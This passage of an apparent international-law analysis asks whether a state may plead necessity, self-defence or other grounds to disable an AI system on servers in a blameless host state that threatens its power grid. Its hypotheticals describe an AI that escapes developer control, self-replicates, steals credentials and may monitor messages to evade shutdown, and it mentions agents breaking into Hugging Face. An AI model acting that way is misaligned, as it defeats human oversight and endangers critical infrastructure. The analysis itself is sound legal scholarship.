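Traditionally, an attack counted as an armed attack only if a state carried it out, sent the armed group that did, or was substantially involved in that group's attack. Arimatsu and Schmitt describe how this view was challenged after 11 September 2001, when al-Qaeda attacked the United States without any state's meaningful involvement. The UN Security Council, NATO and individual governments treated self-defence as available against such groups. The United States and its partners acted on that basis in Afghanistan and later against the armed group Islamic State.

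The ICJ was more cautious. Arimatsu and Schmitt read its 2004 advisory opinion on Israel's wall in occupied Palestinian territory and its 2005 *Armed Activities* judgment (Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Uganda) as signs that the court was uncomfortable with self-defence against attacks that have no clear connection to a state. Two decades later, O'Meara still considers the question unresolved, although he thinks practice and scholarship are moving towards accepting a right of self-defence against such attacks. A majority of the Tallinn experts accepted this right.

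Even if they are right, the threatened state has shown only that it may defend itself against the attackers, not that it may do so inside the territory of a host that did not attack it. The Commission explains that Article 21 mainly excuses acts against the attacking state and leaves open how self-defence affects third states.

### What if the host is unwilling or unable to act?

Some governments fill that gap with the unwilling or unable doctrine. They argue that a victim may use force against private attackers in another country without its consent if its government will not or cannot stop them. Deeks, a leading defender of the doctrine, derives it by analogy from the law of neutrality. In a war between two states, a neutral country must not let either side use its territory as a base, and if it fails to prevent this, the other side may act there.

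Deeks applies the doctrine to a case like the AI example. In her scenario, the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah uses servers in Turkey to send false coordinates to Israeli military aircraft, and two jets crash into the sea. She argues that Israel may disable the servers if Turkey is unwilling or unable to stop the attack. However, she assumes that private groups can commit armed attacks, which the ICJ was reluctant to accept.

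Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (2023) sets out governments' positions, relying largely on a 2016 survey. Ten states had expressly invoked the doctrine: the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Canada, Australia, Russia, Turkey and Israel. Belgium, Iran and South Africa had used similar reasoning without the phrase. Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador and Cuba objected to it, mainly because they thought it violated state sovereignty.

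This count probably overstates the support. Russia used the doctrine in 2002 to justify force against Chechen rebels in Georgia, but in 2014, when other states were bombing Islamic State in Syria, it said such operations needed either the local government's consent or the Security Council's approval. France took part in that campaign, and the survey classed its position as ambiguous, but a 2019 French defence ministry paper expressly rejected the doctrine for cyber operations, as O'Meara notes. O'Meara concludes that the doctrine is not clearly established law and that relying on it is legally risky.

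Unlike countermeasures, the "unwilling or unable" doctrine can apply to a blameless host. A government that has lost control of the region around the data centre may have broken no rule, but it is certainly unable to help. A host that has not heard about the AI system is a more doubtful case. It isn't unwilling, and it seems wrong to call it unable when a telephone call might get the servers switched off. But Deeks acknowledged in 2013 that international law did not settle whether the victim had to ask for help first.

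Terranova worries that, under the present doctrine, almost any sophisticated AI attack launched from a poor country might entitle a stronger state to use force there, because few poor countries could stop such an attack. She proposes dropping the word "unable". A victim would then have to offer help, and could use force only if the host refused both to deal with the threat and to accept assistance that was reasonably likely to work.

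Under Terranova's rule, a host that let foreign engineers advise its police on which machines to unplug would be fairly safe. But she would also let the victim go further without permission if the victim decided, after working with the host, that the agreed assistance was not enough. This exception revives one of the main objections to the doctrine, that the victim judges the host's efforts and nobody else has to confirm its judgment.

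### Can an AI system commit an armed attack?

The private attackers in this debate are usually people. Deeks writes about Hezbollah, O'Meara about hackers, terrorist groups and companies, and Terranova about terrorists who use AI as a weapon. If a terrorist group had aimed the system at the power grid, it would matter little that the weapon was an AI. O'Meara notes that the ICJ said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the Charter's rules on force apply whatever weapons are used. These writers do not settle what happens if no human ordered the attack.

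Article 51 of the Charter gives the threatened state some help because it refers to an armed attack against a state without specifying who must carry it out. The scale-and-effects test also helps, since a power failure does the same harm to people whether a general, a criminal or a machine causes it.

But destructive effects alone do not make an event an armed attack. An earthquake can destroy a power grid without being one. O'Meara also requires a state to direct its defence at the perpetrator, and holds that it may not respond with force if it cannot identify the author of a cyberattack. If an AI system selected its own target, it is hard to say who the author is. Deeks is less strict and says it is unclear whether the victim must know for certain who attacked it.

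Nobody told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. If they had brought down a foreign power grid while looking for answers to their hacking test, lawyers could have called it an armed attack by a company or a very serious accident. "Accident" seems more natural, and it would probably leave the victim without a right of self-defence. If the agents had brought down the grid to achieve a goal of their own, "attack" would fit better, but it would still be uncertain whether a machine could be the attacker in law.

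A threatened state that relied on self-defence would therefore need others to accept several disputed claims, including that the blackout was grave enough to justify self-defence, that self-defence is available even if no state was behind it, and that force was permissible on the host's territory.

### Do any of the other grounds help?

Consent would solve the problem, but the threatened state cannot assume it. The Commission requires a state to actually express its consent, so it is not enough that the host would surely have agreed if anyone had reached it. But consent can be implicit. In the *Savarkar* case of 1911, a tribunal found that France had implicitly agreed to an arrest on its soil because a French gendarme had helped the British authorities make it. If the host's cyber agency helped foreign engineers isolate the servers, the threatened state could argue that the host had consented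 in the same way.

Permission from the data centre's owner would not be enough, because Article 20 concerns the consent of states. The official who consents must also have the authority to do so. If the host agreed to let the threatened state isolate 400 servers, that consent would not cover copying the hospital records.

The UN Security Council could authorise the operation, including the use of force, without finding that the host had done anything wrong. But any of its five permanent members could veto the resolution, and O'Meara thinks the speed of cyberattacks makes this route unrealistic.

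Distress might excuse an individual official, although the Commission treats more general emergencies as a matter of necessity. A doctor at a state hospital who disabled the servers to keep her own patients' ventilators running could perhaps rely on distress. But she would lose that excuse if disabling them was likely to create a comparable danger for patients in the host state, for example by cutting off access to their records.

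Force majeure is no better, since the tribunal in the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration between New Zealand and France required absolute and material impossibility.

The table below compares these grounds, assuming that the host has neither agreed to the operation nor breached any duty.

| Ground | What it requires of the host | Is it open in the example? |
|---|---|---|
| Countermeasure against the host | An earlier breach of an obligation owed to the threatened state | No |
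| Countermeasure for lack of due diligence | A failure to take feasible steps against harm it knew about or, on some views, should have known about | No, but it could become available if the host refused to act |
| Self-defence against the host | Responsibility for an armed attack | No |
| Self-defence under the unwilling or unable doctrine | Unwillingness or inability to stop an armed attack, even without fault | Doubtful, because the doctrine is disputed and the AI system's conduct may not be an armed attack |
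| Consent | Actual agreement from someone with authority to give it | Only if the host agrees in time |
| Security Council authorisation | Nothing | In principle, but a decision within 36 hours is unlikely |
| Distress | Nothing | No, except perhaps for an official saving people in their care |
| Force majeure | Nothing | No |
| Necessity | No fault or consent, but the operation must not seriously impair the host's own essential interests | Possibly, if the threatened state meets all the conditions of Article 25 |

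## How does necessity work when the host state has done nothing wrong?

A state can plead necessity against a blameless host because the plea rests on the acting state's own situation, whereas consent, self-defence and countermeasures rest on something the affected state did, such as agreeing, attacking or breaking a rule. The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) describes an "irreconcilable conflict" between one of a state's essential interests and one of its obligations. In the example, the threatened state has an essential interest in keeping its power grid running and an obligation to respect the host's sovereignty. If it can save the grid only by disabling the 400 servers, it cannot do both. The conflict would be the same if the host were a close ally with an excellent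 cyber agency.

According to the Commission, necessity allows a state to leave an obligation unperformed only "for the time being", and only if the obligation is less weighty or urgent than the interest at stake. The obligation survives, so once the danger has passed, the threatened state must again respect the host's sovereignty in full.

Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist who gave the Articles on State Responsibility their basic structure, proposed the rule as draft article 33 in 1980, in an addendum to his eighth report to the International Law Commission. Members saw from the start that the plea could hurt a state that had done no wrong. In the records around the Commission's *1618th Meeting* (1980), one member calls it "indispensable that the innocent State should be indemnified" and proposes an extra paragraph on the subject. The final commentary still refers to an "innocent third State"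 when it explains why the acting state may owe compensation.

Not everyone accepted Ago's idea. In 1990, the *Rainbow Warrior* tribunal called the Commission's draft "controversial". Most of that doubt ended with the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), a dispute over dams on the Danube. Hungary pleaded necessity because it feared the dams would damage the environment. The Court rejected the plea on the facts, but held that customary international law recognises necessity as a ground for precluding wrongfulness. It added that states can rely on this ground only exceptionally, and that the state pleading necessity is not the sole judge of whether it meets the conditions.

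### What does Article 25 require?

Article 25 says that a state may *not* plead necessity unless it meets certain conditions. The Commission chose this negative wording to emphasise that the plea is exceptional and to discourage abuse. The state must satisfy all of the following:

- A grave and imminent peril threatens an essential interest.
- The otherwise unlawful act is the only way to safeguard that interest.
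- The act does not seriously impair an essential interest of the state whose rights it breaches, or of the international community as a whole.
- The obligation that the state breaches does not itself exclude the plea.
- The state has not contributed to the emergency, which the Commission takes to mean a substantial contribution.

Some obligations exclude a plea of necessity. Certain humanitarian treaties on armed conflict do so expressly, and under Article 26 no circumstance can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which states may never depart, such as the prohibition of genocide. The ordinary duty to respect another state's sovereignty does not exclude the plea.

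### Does it matter that the danger comes from a machine?

A plea of necessity under Article 25 does not depend on who or what caused the peril. Arimatsu and Schmitt call the plea "agnostic as to the source of the harm". They had in mind hackers nobody can identify, private groups acting alone, and governments whose involvement nobody can prove. They do not discuss AI systems that act on their own, but the analogy is easy to draw, because the plea concerns the danger to the grid. A threatened state can therefore plead necessity without settling whether a machine can commit an armed attack.

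The bombing of the *Torrey Canyon* shows how a government can act out of necessity without accusing anyone. In March 1967, the Liberian oil tanker ran aground on rocks off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and its oil threatened the English coast. After other attempts to deal with the spill failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. It offered no legal justification, but stressed the extreme danger and said it had tried everything else first. No international protest followed, and states later concluded a convention for similar cases.

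Britain destroyed the *Torrey Canyon*, a ship registered in Liberia, without claiming that Liberia had broken any rule, so Liberia's position resembled the host's. But the ship was already a wreck and lay outside Liberian territory. An operation against the data centre intrudes much further on the host's rights, because the data centre is in use and stands inside the host's borders.

Arimatsu and Schmitt discuss a closer parallel, in which a private group runs cyber operations from the territory of a state that cannot stop them. The group's conduct is not attributable to that state, and the state's inability to stop it means that it has not breached its duty of due diligence. They conclude that a victim state that acted against the group there would not necessarily be responsible for violating the host state's sovereignty if it met all the conditions of Article 25. Their reasoning would be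 the same if an AI system took the group's place.

The reason the host is blameless matters, though. The government in their example is unable to help, whereas the host in the AI example doesn't know. The threatened state can inform the host by telephone, which affects whether a disabling operation is the only way.

### Is the threat to the grid serious enough?

A working electricity supply is almost certainly an essential interest. Older authority was much stricter. In the *Russian Indemnity* arbitration, the Ottoman Empire argued that its financial difficulties excused a late payment. The tribunal thought a state could be excused only if complying with its obligation would be "self-destructive", and did not believe that paying 6 million francs would have imperilled the empire. Governments have since relied on necessity to protect many other interests, including the environment and the safety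 of civilians, and the Commission says what counts as essential depends on all the circumstances.

The Tallinn Manual's experts describe an essential interest as one of "fundamental and great importance" to the state concerned, and the Netherlands includes the electricity grid. Arimatsu and Schmitt add that the test is objective, so a government cannot satisfy it merely by labelling something "critical infrastructure". Their example is a port, which may be essential to a country that imports most of its food and medicine by sea but not to one that brings them in by road. By the same reasoning, a grid that keeps hospitals and water pumps running would qualify, but a state lottery would not, even if the government listed its computers as critical infrastructure.

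The peril must also be grave, which the Tallinn experts take to mean that it would destroy the interest or make it "largely dysfunctional". For Germany, the more important the interest is to the basic functioning of the state, the less grave the peril must be. Germany also accepts that large-scale loss of function can be grave without physical injury. A state that pleads necessity therefore does not have to show that the danger amounts to an armed attack, and France has confirmed that it might invoke the plea below that threshold.

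A regional blackout lasting several days in winter would very probably be grave enough, but one lasting 20 minutes probably would not. In the example, the engineers forecast when the power will fail but not for how long, and the threatened state's lawyers would need an estimate of both. Repeated short interruptions could still be grave enough together. Arimatsu and Schmitt consider an operation that repeatedly cuts the power for purely malicious purposes but breaks nothing, and think necessity might be available against it if the victim met the plea's other strict conditions.

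### When is a peril imminent?

In the Danube case, the ICJ said that imminence means "immediacy" or "proximity" and goes "far beyond the concept of 'possibility'". But a peril far in the future can still be imminent once it is established that the delay makes it no "less certain and inevitable", so the test depends on probability as well as timing.

According to the Commission's commentary, the peril must be objectively established. It is not enough that a government fears it or that it depends on something else happening first. A state can plead necessity without complete certainty, even if experts disagree about how serious the danger is or when it will materialise, as long as the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

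The blackout meets this test fairly easily, because the AI system is already interfering with the grid and the engineers expect the power to fail within 36 hours. Arimatsu and Schmitt, like the Tallinn experts, think the threatened state could still plead necessity after the power failed. The commentary says that in cases of necessity the peril "will not yet have occurred", which might suggest otherwise, but they reject that reading because it would prevent a state from limiting harm that had already begun.

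The Tallinn experts also apply to necessity the "last window of opportunity" approach that some governments use for self-defence. Under this approach, a state may act when it is about to lose its last chance to prevent the harm effectively, even if the harm is some way off. Suppose reliable intelligence showed that the AI system would attack the grid in March, but would leave the 400 servers next Tuesday for machines that nobody could find. The threatened state could act on Monday, because by the time the attack was close it would be too late to do anything.

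This approach determines when a state may respond to a danger, but the state must still show that the danger is real, and a closing window for action does not prove that. In the experts' example, the victim has reliable intelligence that a private group is going to launch a sufficiently serious operation.

### Is a self-copying system an imminent peril before it harms anyone?

Suppose instead that the AI system has never interfered with the grid. It has escaped its developer's control, occupies the same 400 servers, and has copied itself to 30 more since yesterday. Apart from stealing credentials and computing time, it has caused no harm. The threatened state's cyber agency believes the system could attack the grid and wants to disable it while it is still mostly in one place.

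The agency has a reasonable point about timing. If the system can spread as models did in the replication experiments of 2026, each day of delay could put it on more servers and involve more owners and governments. By the time the system attacked something, an operation might no longer be able to stop it.

But this shows only that the time to act is running out. A system's copying itself is evidence that it can survive and is hard to remove, but it is little evidence of whether the system will attack a power grid, let alone this one. An attack that depends on what the system decides to do next seems to be the kind of "contingent" peril that the Commission excludes. Hungary's plea failed partly because the environmental damage it feared was still uncertain, even though Hungary knew what the dams would do to the river's flow.

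The agency cannot say with the same certainty what the AI system will do as Russia could about seal hunters in an older case in the commentary. In 1893, Russia feared that unrestricted hunting would exterminate a population of fur seals, so it banned sealing in an area of the high seas where it had no jurisdiction. It stressed that the ban was "essentially precautionary", which might seem to help the agency, but the hunting season was about to begin and everyone knew what the hunters were coming to do.

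The threatened state could instead argue that the essential interest is humanity's ability to shut the system down, and that every new copy already harms that interest. The Commission allows a state to act for an essential interest of the international community as a whole. On this argument, the peril would be certain and immediate. But being able to shut a system down matters mainly because of what the system might do otherwise, so the state would face the same uncertainty when it had to show that the loss of control was grave.

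A government that wanted to disconnect the servers because of a 5% chance that the system would kill millions of people would be asking for a change in the law. Arimatsu and Schmitt understand Article 25 to require a threat that is "objectively likely (or underway)", and Germany's sliding scale adjusts the required gravity to the importance of the interest, without mentioning probability. This may well be a poor rule for catastrophic risks from AI, since it grew out of disputes about debts, dams and oil spills. The government could argue that a very large harm should require less proof. With millions of lives at risk, a 5% chance could seem enough to justify disconnecting some rented servers, and many governments would probably act on it.

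Further evidence could show that the peril is imminent and not just possible. The system's logs might contain a plan to shut down the threatened state's substations on a particular date, or a copy in another country might already have cut off the power there and begun probing the threatened state's grid. The copying would then matter because it would explain why the threatened state could not wait for the attack to start. Without such evidence, a system that has harmed nobody is usually only a possible peril. The threatened state should still warn the host at once, because the host can switch off machines on its own territory without pleading necessity.

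### Is the disabling operation really the only way?

Governments that plead necessity before a court or tribunal most often lose on the condition that breaking the obligation must be the only way to prevent the harm. *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies* (Lahmann, 2023) quotes the jurist James Crawford on this point, "'only' means 'only'". If a lawful alternative would work, the state must use it, even if it is more expensive or less convenient.

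In the example, the threatened state would have to consider several alternatives. The grid operator might be able to secure its own network, which would also rule out self-defence. It might instead be able to send staff to run the substations by hand. Internet providers in the threatened state might block traffic from the 400 servers, or the developer might still have a way to stop the system. The state could not reject running the grid by hand for a week just because it would be slow and costly.

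An alternative can be so harmful that it no longer protects the interest. If the operator could save the grid by cutting off each district for an hour in turn, the threatened state would probably have to accept that. But if the only domestic solution were to turn off the whole region's electricity for three days, the state would be causing the blackout it was trying to prevent.

The threatened state may also have to accept help. The Commission says the possible "ways" include cooperation with other states and through international organisations. A neighbouring country might, for example, offer to send engineers who could cut off the system's access to the grid. Most of the Tallinn experts thought a victim could not plead necessity while a feasible lawful alternative of this kind was available. A minority would have considered only what the victim could do by itself.

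If nothing lawful would work, the threatened state must choose the least harmful unlawful method. Arimatsu and Schmitt derive this from the "only way" condition, provided the options are about equally likely to succeed. If suspending the system's accounts would stop the attack as reliably as wiping the servers, the threatened state could not wipe them. The Commission adds that the plea covers only what is strictly necessary. An agency that stayed in the data centre's network after the system had stopped, to find out who had built the system, would have no excuse for that part of the operation.

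Success does not have to be certain. Arimatsu and Schmitt say that no agreed threshold exists and suggest asking what a reasonable state would do in similar circumstances. Lahmann is particularly concerned about hindsight, because a tribunal that knows how an emergency ended can nearly always find something else the government might have tried. He argues that the tribunal should consider only what the government could reasonably have known when it had to decide.

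In return, Lahmann expects states to have an emergency plan that moves from purely defensive steps, such as patching software and disconnecting parts of a network, to more intrusive ones. If a state followed its plan openly, a tribunal should give it the benefit of the doubt, even if later analysis showed that a milder step would have been enough. For a grid operator, this could mean practising manual control and writing down in advance what would have to fail before anyone considered an operation abroad.

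Necessity is also harder to invoke when the AI system has copied itself widely. Suppose copies in five countries are all sending commands to the grid. Disabling the 400 servers in the host state would not prevent the blackout, because the other copies would carry on. The host could then object that the operation could not have saved the grid, let alone been the only way to save it.

Arbitrators faced a similar difficulty when Argentina pleaded necessity over its economic crisis of 1998–2002. Lahmann reports that the legal scholars Federica Paddeu and Michael Waibel think it artificial to test each measure alone when only a combination can tackle the crisis. He doubts that their argument matters much for cyber incidents, which usually have a single identifiable source. That is true of malware controlled from one server, but much less true of a system that copies itself. For such a system,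 it would be fairer to assess the five operations together. The threatened state would then have to show that it had a realistic plan for all five countries, since disabling one group of servers and ignoring the rest would harm a host state without stopping the system.

### Must the threatened state ask the host first?

The threatened state must normally ask the host for help first, because the host may be the best lawful alternative. A state that never asked can hardly show that the host would not have helped. According to Arimatsu and Schmitt, the threatened state cannot plead necessity if the host is willing and able to prevent the danger. This holds even if the threatened state has better technology and could act faster. If the host sends its police to the data centre with plenty of time left, the threatened state must therefore let them work.

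Unlike the rules on countermeasures, Article 25 does not expressly require the acting state to contact the other state first. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) states most clearly that a victim should contact the host. It does so in explaining norm 13(c), under which states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. Experts from 25 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, reached consensus on the report.

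The report says that an affected state "should notify" the state from which the activity comes. That state should acknowledge the message and make every reasonable effort to help establish whether somebody has committed a wrongful act. Acknowledging the message does not mean admitting that it is true. The report also says that a state is not responsible for an incident merely because the incident came from its territory or because it was notified. A government can therefore answer a warning without accepting blame, which ought to make a quick reply easier.

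Norm 13(h) fits the example even better. Under this norm, states should respond to appropriate requests to mitigate malicious activity from their territory against another state's critical infrastructure. The experts recommend that states agree in advance on contact points and common templates, so that requests are complete and the host state replies with what help it can give and when. With a template, the host in the example might not have spent 16 hours asking for evidence.

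These norms do not bind states. The experts call them voluntary, although UNIDIR's *Unpacking United Nations OEWG on ICT* (2026) observes that governments still mix voluntary expectations with mandatory rules when discussing the norms. A threatened state would not break international law simply by ignoring norm 13(c), but it would damage its own case, because it still has to prove that it had no other way to avert the threat.

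Lahmann reaches much the same result. He thinks notifying the other state should normally be one of the steps before an intrusive measure, unless there are strong indications that asking would be futile or even counterproductive.

### What if there are too few hours left?

The threatened state's deadline for acting is the last point at which it can still act effectively. Suppose a disabling operation would take four hours from the order until the last server stopped, and the grid would need another two hours to stabilise. If the blackout is 20 hours away, the threatened state can wait up to 14 hours. It should use that time to answer the host's questions and try its own defences, and it can prepare the operation without starting it.

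If the host has still not replied after those 14 hours, asking has failed as an alternative. The same is true if the host is willing to help but cannot act in time, for example because its court will not sit until Monday. Arimatsu and Schmitt's phrase "willing and able" must surely include the ability to act before the harm occurs. The case is harder if the host promises to disconnect the servers one hour before the expected blackout. The engineers' forecast could easily be wrong by an hour, so a reasonable government might decide not to rely on the promise. But it should at least tell the host why it needs an earlier deadline and ask whether the police can go sooner.

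Sometimes the threatened state has almost no time to ask the host state first. Lahmann opens with a hypothetical attack on a Norwegian gas pipeline. Malware is causing pressure changes that will probably burst the pipe within hours, and specialists have traced it to a server near Moscow that they could destroy remotely. Norway could telephone the Russian authorities, but it could not wait long for an investigation. Similarly, if the threatened state discovered the AI system only six hours before the blackout, it would have to warn the host and start the operation at almost the same time. The warning would still be useful because the host could protect the hospital records or take over the shutdown.

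A warning might be counterproductive if the AI system could read it. A system that had broken into the data centre's email might see the host's officials asking about the 400 servers and move before anyone unplugged them. An older version of this worry is that a government might tip off the hackers it is supposed to stop. The threatened state would need evidence that the system was watching those messages, and even then it could try a safer channel, such as a call between embassies. General distrust of the host would not be enough, because that would excuse the states most likely to act alone from asking the host first.

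### Does necessity apply because nothing else does?

Arimatsu and Schmitt recommend necessity as a "gap-filling response option". The case for using it against a blameless host is largely an argument by elimination. The other five circumstances precluding wrongfulness either are unavailable against this host or, like self-defence, depend on disputed claims, so if any of the six excuses the operation, it is most likely necessity.

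This is a good reason for a lawyer to look at Article 25 first. It does not show that the operation is lawful, because it is possible that none of the six circumstances applies. International law does not guarantee a state in danger a lawful way to act on another state's territory.

The Tallinn Manual experts could not agree on whether necessity can excuse a use of force. Those who thought it sometimes can argued that states might otherwise have no recourse against a serious cyber operation. The others replied that force needs its own legal basis, either self-defence or authorisation by the Security Council. The second group seems to have the better argument, since states may have intended to leave some threats without a forcible remedy when they restricted force so tightly. The threatened state can avoid most of the problem by suspending the AI system remotely and leaving the machines undamaged.

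As with countermeasures, it is unsettled whether an ally may carry out the operation or help with it. Arimatsu and Schmitt explain that the answer may depend on whether necessity is a justification, which makes the act lawful, or an excuse, which only spares the endangered state from responsibility. An ally could probably help under a justification, but under an excuse it might be responsible for its own part. The Commission's commentary does not settle which one necessity is.

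Arguing by elimination is weak because the case for necessity can change with the facts while the other grounds remain unavailable. In the original example, suppose the grid operator's repairs have failed, the host has not replied, and the last moment for an effective operation has arrived. The threatened state then has a strong claim that the peril is grave and imminent and that it has no other way to avert it. It must still avoid seriously impairing the host's essential interests, such as the care of patients whose records are in the building.

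Suppose the host's police reach the data centre ten hours before the blackout and start disconnecting servers. Countermeasures and self-defence are still unavailable, and the plea of necessity now fails too, because the host is dealing with the danger. Necessity also fails if the AI system has only copied itself and there is no evidence that it will attack anything. Since necessity was the only ground left against the blameless host, a disabling operation would be unlawful in both cases.

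## What protection does the host state keep?

Suppose the blackout is hours away, nothing lawful will stop it, the host has not replied, and the threatened state has satisfied the rest of Article 25. Under Article 25(1)(b), the threatened state still cannot plead necessity if its operation against the data centre would seriously impair an essential interest of the host state or of the international community as a whole.

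This limit does not rise with the danger. Arimatsu and Schmitt explain that while the harm to the host stays below the limit, the threatened state's interests clearly outweigh the host's, because the plea already requires a grave peril. Once the harm becomes serious, the threatened state has no plea, even if the disaster it faces is far worse than the harm it would cause.

### Would losing the hospital records be serious enough?

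Arimatsu and Schmitt count healthcare among the essential interests of every state, alongside power, food and clean water. A threatened state that wants to keep the power on in its own hospitals can therefore hardly deny that the host has an essential interest in treating patients. It is uncertain whether the operation would seriously impair that interest, and Article 25 does not define "seriously".

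Two hours offline would be a nuisance if the data centre serves a few clinics that keep their own copies. But if it serves every hospital in a province and has no backup, doctors might spend a night treating patients without knowing their allergies or current medicines. Twelve hours of that would probably be serious, and permanently deleting the records almost certainly would be. The threatened state may not know which situation it faces, because the host and the data centre's operator have the facts. So it has its own reason to keep calling them and to choose a method that leaves the records online.

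Arimatsu and Schmitt think borderline harm to the host should count as serious, because a state that pleads necessity exempts itself from the law. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, considers states that answer cyber attacks with tools that act without real-time human direction. He concludes that a state is responsible for sufficiently severe effects on another state's essential interests even if it did not anticipate them. If the threatened state sent its own AI agent to stop the system, and the agent also scrambled the patient database, the state could not invoke necessity for that damage, even if the damage was unexpected.

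Whether an intrusion seriously impairs an essential interest of the host state should depend on its actual effects. Locking 400 servers for a day infringes the host's sovereignty, but the host can still govern its territory and care for its people. The host might argue that its territorial integrity is itself an essential interest, which any intrusion seriously impairs, but then no state could ever plead necessity for a breach of sovereignty.

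### Should the cap give way to a much larger disaster?

Suppose the blackout would last a week in January and kill 5,000 people. The threatened state can prevent it only by cutting the power to the whole data centre, and five patients in the host state will probably die because their doctors cannot see their records. On Arimatsu and Schmitt's reading, the threatened state may not cut the power. Many people would find this perverse, since a life is worth the same in either state.

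The International Law Commission's commentary gives some support to this objection. It explains the cap as a requirement that the interest relied on outweigh all other considerations on a reasonable assessment of the competing interests. That sounds like ordinary weighing, in which 5,000 deaths would count for more than five. But the article itself contains no such comparison and makes the absence of serious impairment a separate condition, so Arimatsu and Schmitt's stricter reading fits the text better.

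The main argument for the strict reading is that the host has done nothing to deserve the loss. Its patients did not agree to die for another country's grid, and the government that would sacrifice them answers to different voters. Arimatsu and Schmitt would allow serious harm to a state's essential interests only if that state's wrongful conduct justified countermeasures or self-defence. A pure weighing test would also favour populous countries, which could nearly always show that more of their own people were at risk. The 5,000 deaths are also less certain than the harm to the host, because they are a forecast by the threatened state's own experts, while the data centre would lose power immediately.

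Robert Sloane (2012), an American law professor, is wary in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity* of carrying the idea of a "lesser evil" from national criminal law into international law, which has no reliable counterpart to the legislatures and courts that limit such a defence at home. Yet he wants states and tribunals to compare the competing interests openly, guided by human dignity and welfare instead of the survival of states. By that standard it would be hard to ignore the 5,000, although he would presumably want somebody other than the threatened state to make the comparison.

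The clause on the international community also gives outsiders some protection. If the data centre also carried most of a region's internet traffic, the threatened state could not shut it down merely because the host itself would cope. The threatened state may also act for an interest of the international community, so it would have a stronger case if the system endangered 40 countries than if it endangered a single grid. Even then, the text protects the host's essential interests.

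The strict rule seems defensible for a regional blackout. It is much harder to defend if the system is about to kill millions of people. A government facing that threat would probably act regardless of legal advice, and a tribunal that wanted to avoid applying the rule could rely on the commentary's language about competing interests.

### Is the cap really part of customary law?

The threatened state might argue that the cap does not bind it. In *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, the German lawyer Christian Schaller finds little state practice to support the cap. In 1832, for example, British law officers advised that Portugal could seize British-owned property to supply its troops, despite a treaty, if this was indispensable to the state's safety. Nobody weighed Portugal's interests against Britain's, and Schaller finds no such weighing in a 1939 case about Greek debts to a Belgian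 company either.

In the Danube case, the ICJ included the cap in a list of conditions that it said "reflect customary international law". Sloane objects that the Court cited only the Commission's draft article as authority, and that the Commission then cited the Court in support of the final version.

Even so, the threatened state would be unwise to rely on these doubts. According to Schaller, the older cases that lack a cap mostly concerned threats to a state's existence. A government that wants to plead necessity for a regional blackout needs the modern rule, which protects any essential interest. It can hardly rely on the easier threshold in Article 25 while ignoring the condition that protects the host state.

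### What does the *Caroline* incident show about force?

The closest early case of a state using force abroad against a danger from private actors is the *Caroline* incident of 1837. The *Caroline*, an American-owned vessel, was carrying recruits and military supplies to rebels fighting British rule in Canada. British forces entered United States territory and destroyed the vessel.

The United States protested. The British minister in Washington defended the raid as a "necessity of self-defence and self-preservation". Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain had to prove a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The governments closed the matter in letters exchanged in 1842, agreeing that an overpowering necessity could suspend the duty to respect another state's territory. Lord Ashburton, Britain's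 special envoy, added that the suspension had to be as short and as limited as possible.

Lawyers often treat Webster's words as the classic test for self-defence against an attack that has not yet happened. The International Law Commission says the incident really involved a plea of necessity. This reading makes it a useful precedent for the threatened state, because the United States was at peace with Britain, the danger came from private people, and both governments accepted that a state could sometimes cross a border to deal with such a danger.

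The Caroline incident is a poor precedent for using force today. The Commission notes that the law on force had "a quite different basis" in 1837, more than a century before the UN Charter prohibited force between states. The letters also contain nothing like the modern cap. They show that two governments could imagine an intrusion on the soil of a state that had attacked nobody, but not that such an intrusion may now be an armed raid.

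### Can necessity excuse force under the UN Charter?

The disagreement among the Tallinn Manual 2.0 experts, mentioned in the previous section, is partly about the cap. Arimatsu and Schmitt report that the experts who opposed any plea of necessity for force argued that force harms an essential interest of the other state by definition, so a forcible operation could never satisfy Article 25, however small it was. The other experts observed that an operation may count as force without breaking anything or hurting anyone, for instance by permanently disabling a computer system. If states could never plead necessity for force, a state might have to give up its most effective response even though it would injure nobody.

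That worry is reasonable, but it may be a reason to define force more narrowly. A state could then invoke necessity to wipe a server without implying that necessity also justifies bombing.

Article 26 adds a separate obstacle, because no circumstance can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm. Schaller regards the whole Charter ban on force as peremptory and therefore thinks necessity can never be a basis for military action. Arimatsu and Schmitt disagree. They argue that a peremptory norm allows no exceptions, whereas states may lawfully use force in self-defence, with Security Council authorisation or with consent. In their view, only the prohibition of aggression is peremptory, and not every use of force is aggression. The Commission's list of clearly accepted peremptory norms includes the prohibition of aggression but not a general ban on force.

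If Arimatsu and Schmitt are right, Article 26 leaves room for some minor uses of force. But the Commission also says that Article 25 is not meant to cover conduct that other rules already regulate, and gives the use of force as an important example. The Charter already sets out when a state may use force, so a general plea of necessity should not add further grounds. Schmitt, writing alone in 2020, likewise concluded that necessity does not permit force, although the provision he cited concerns only countermeasures.

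The legal scholar Jure Vidmar makes the strongest case for the opposite view in *The Use of Force as a Plea of Necessity* (2017). He argues that because private attackers have no territory of their own, a victim that pursues them abroad always uses force against some state, even if it never fires at that state's army. He thinks the "unwilling or unable" doctrine hides this by treating the private attack as the territorial state's own. The doctrine thus holds a government responsible without fault when it tried its best and failed.

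Vidmar would admit that the force is illegal and let the victim plead necessity afterwards. The general ban on force stays strong, and others judge each excuse on its facts. This approach recognises the host's innocence more clearly than the unwilling or unable doctrine does. It would suit a host that had lost control of the region around the data centre, but it fits less well if the host has not heard about the AI system. It also relies heavily on the *Caroline* and does not really overcome the Commission's point that the Charter has its own rules on force.

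### Three ways to stop the system

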